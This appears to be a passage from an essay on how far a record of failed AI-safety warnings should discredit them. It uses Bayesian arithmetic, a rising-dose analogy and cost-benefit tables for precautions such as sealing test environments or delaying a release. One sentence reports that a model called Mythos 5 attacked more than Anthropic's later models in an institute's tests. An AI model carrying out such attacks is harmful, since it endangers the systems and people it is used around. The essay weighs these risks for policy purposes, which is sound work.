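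Alexander supports this with arithmetic about the war in Ukraine. Each time the West sends Ukraine a new kind of weapon, one theory puts the chance that Russia will use a tactical nuclear weapon at 2%, and another puts it at zero. If the two theories start out equally likely, three deliveries without a nuclear strike lower the probability of the first only from 50% to 48.5%. Alexander applies the same reasoning to people who mock safety advocates for worrying about models trained with 10²³ operations, then 10²⁴, then 10²⁵.

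The essay limits this defence to dangers that grow, such as a rising dose. It gives the contrasting example of Penny Panic, an invented character who warns before every election that the Republicans will become dictators if they win. Nothing makes that outcome more likely each time, so people should stop listening to her as her predictions fail, quickly if she gave a probability of 98% and slowly if she gave 2%.

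Safety advocates may have made fewer failed predictions than their critics suggest. The journalist Kevin Roose has described a "crying wolf problem", in which people discount safety warnings because companies keep releasing systems that don't end the world. The forum contributor who checked the old panics about trains and electricity asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had already failed. No reply met the contributor's admittedly high bar. The search was small and mostly among people who shared the contributor's worries.

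Some proposals called for strict rules on models that now look harmless. A 2023 report by a think tank, The Future Society, put models trained with as few as 10²³ operations in a class that could pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned, though some models above that line were already in public use. People can propose a rule for a possible danger without predicting that it will occur, but someone who proposes such rules at every level can expect to lose credibility. The contributor accepted that the criticism would be fair if no AI capable of disempowering humanity emerged within ten years.

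One of Alexander's readers asked how many increasing doses a patient must survive before the doctor admits that the drug is harmless. Alexander replied that the doctor should consider that possibility from the start and raise its probability as evidence comes in. That answer works for a drug, since everything is toxic at some dose, and for a man's age, since actuaries know how death rates rise. Nobody has a comparable table for AI. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that their critics in AI safety offer no standard argument to respond to. People who warn of a danger without ever giving a probability can always say afterwards that it was low.

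The best reply to Alexander is that the AI case may not resemble a rising dose. Alexander argues that AI must become powerful eventually, and that it would be surprising if it could never hack important systems or help terrorists. Events have borne out that claim about capability, but a catastrophe also depends on propensities and safeguards, which can improve as capability rises. Anthropic's later models attacked less than Mythos 5 in the institute's tests, whatever the reason. People can also learn from each generation of models how to defend themselves against the next. If they learn fast enough, the risk at each release could stay level or fall.

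This reply gives a reason to doubt that the risk is rising, but the patient's argument still fails, because a record of safe releases can't show that the risk is low. The reply also means that both sides should say what they expect. Suppose one advocate gives a 2% chance of disaster at each of ten releases and another gives 20%, and each view starts out as likely as a sceptic's view that the chance is zero. After ten safe releases, the first advocate's view still has a probability of 45%, while the second's has fallen to about 10%, so the record seriously discredits only the second advocate's warnings.

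### What weak evidence can justify

Whether to believe a warning and whether to act on it are separate questions, because action also depends on what is at stake. In the simplest version, a precaution is worth taking if

probability of harm × size of the loss × share of the risk removed > cost of the precaution

Suppose a company thinks its next model has a 1% chance of causing an accident that costs $1 billion. The company then sees a list of recent incidents with a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises its estimate to 2.9%. The company can seal its test environments and monitor them better, or delay the model for six months.

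| | Seal and monitor | Delay six months |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $8 million | $200 million |
| Share of the risk removed | Half | All |
| Expected saving at 1% | $5 million | $10 million |
| Expected saving at 2.9% | $15 million | $29 million |
| Probability needed to justify it | 1.6% | 20% |

The list is weak evidence, and an accident remains very unlikely, but the list is enough to justify the smaller precaution. To justify the delay, it would need a likelihood ratio of about 25. Writers who move from "this is worrying" to a demand for drastic action often don't calculate whether the evidence is strong enough for that action. Opponents who reject every precaution because the case for catastrophe is unproven overlook that weak evidence can justify a small one.

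The obvious objection is that this reasoning can justify any alarm, as long as the imagined loss is large enough. If the loss is human extinction and someone values it at $1,000 trillion, the six-month delay becomes worthwhile at a probability of one in five million. Someone could assign that probability to almost any story, so the delay would be justified even without the list of incidents.

One reply is that precautions can also cause harm. A delay could hold back medical research or give a less careful competitor the lead, and an opponent could claim, just as speculatively, that either would lead to enormous losses. With probabilities that small, the result depends on which story someone told first. There should also be some reason to think the precaution would work, since the formula multiplies the loss by the share of the risk removed, and nobody can estimate that share for a vaguely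 described danger. A useful check is to ask whether the person arguing for the precaution would give up as much to prevent every other danger with equally good evidence behind it.

These replies are strongest against tiny probabilities. They don't justify dismissing a danger that well-informed people put at several per cent, because the case for acting on it no longer depends on an absurdly large loss. People who agree on the probability can still disagree about what to do, because they have different stakes. If losing the flock would be a hundred times as bad for a shepherd as raising an alarm, it makes sense to raise one whenever the chance of a wolf exceeds 1 in 100. If the loss would be only ten times as bad for the neighbours as running up the hill, they should come only when the chance exceeds 1 in 10. At 1 in 20, the shepherd is right to shout and the neighbours are right to stay at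 home, unless the shepherd pays them to come.
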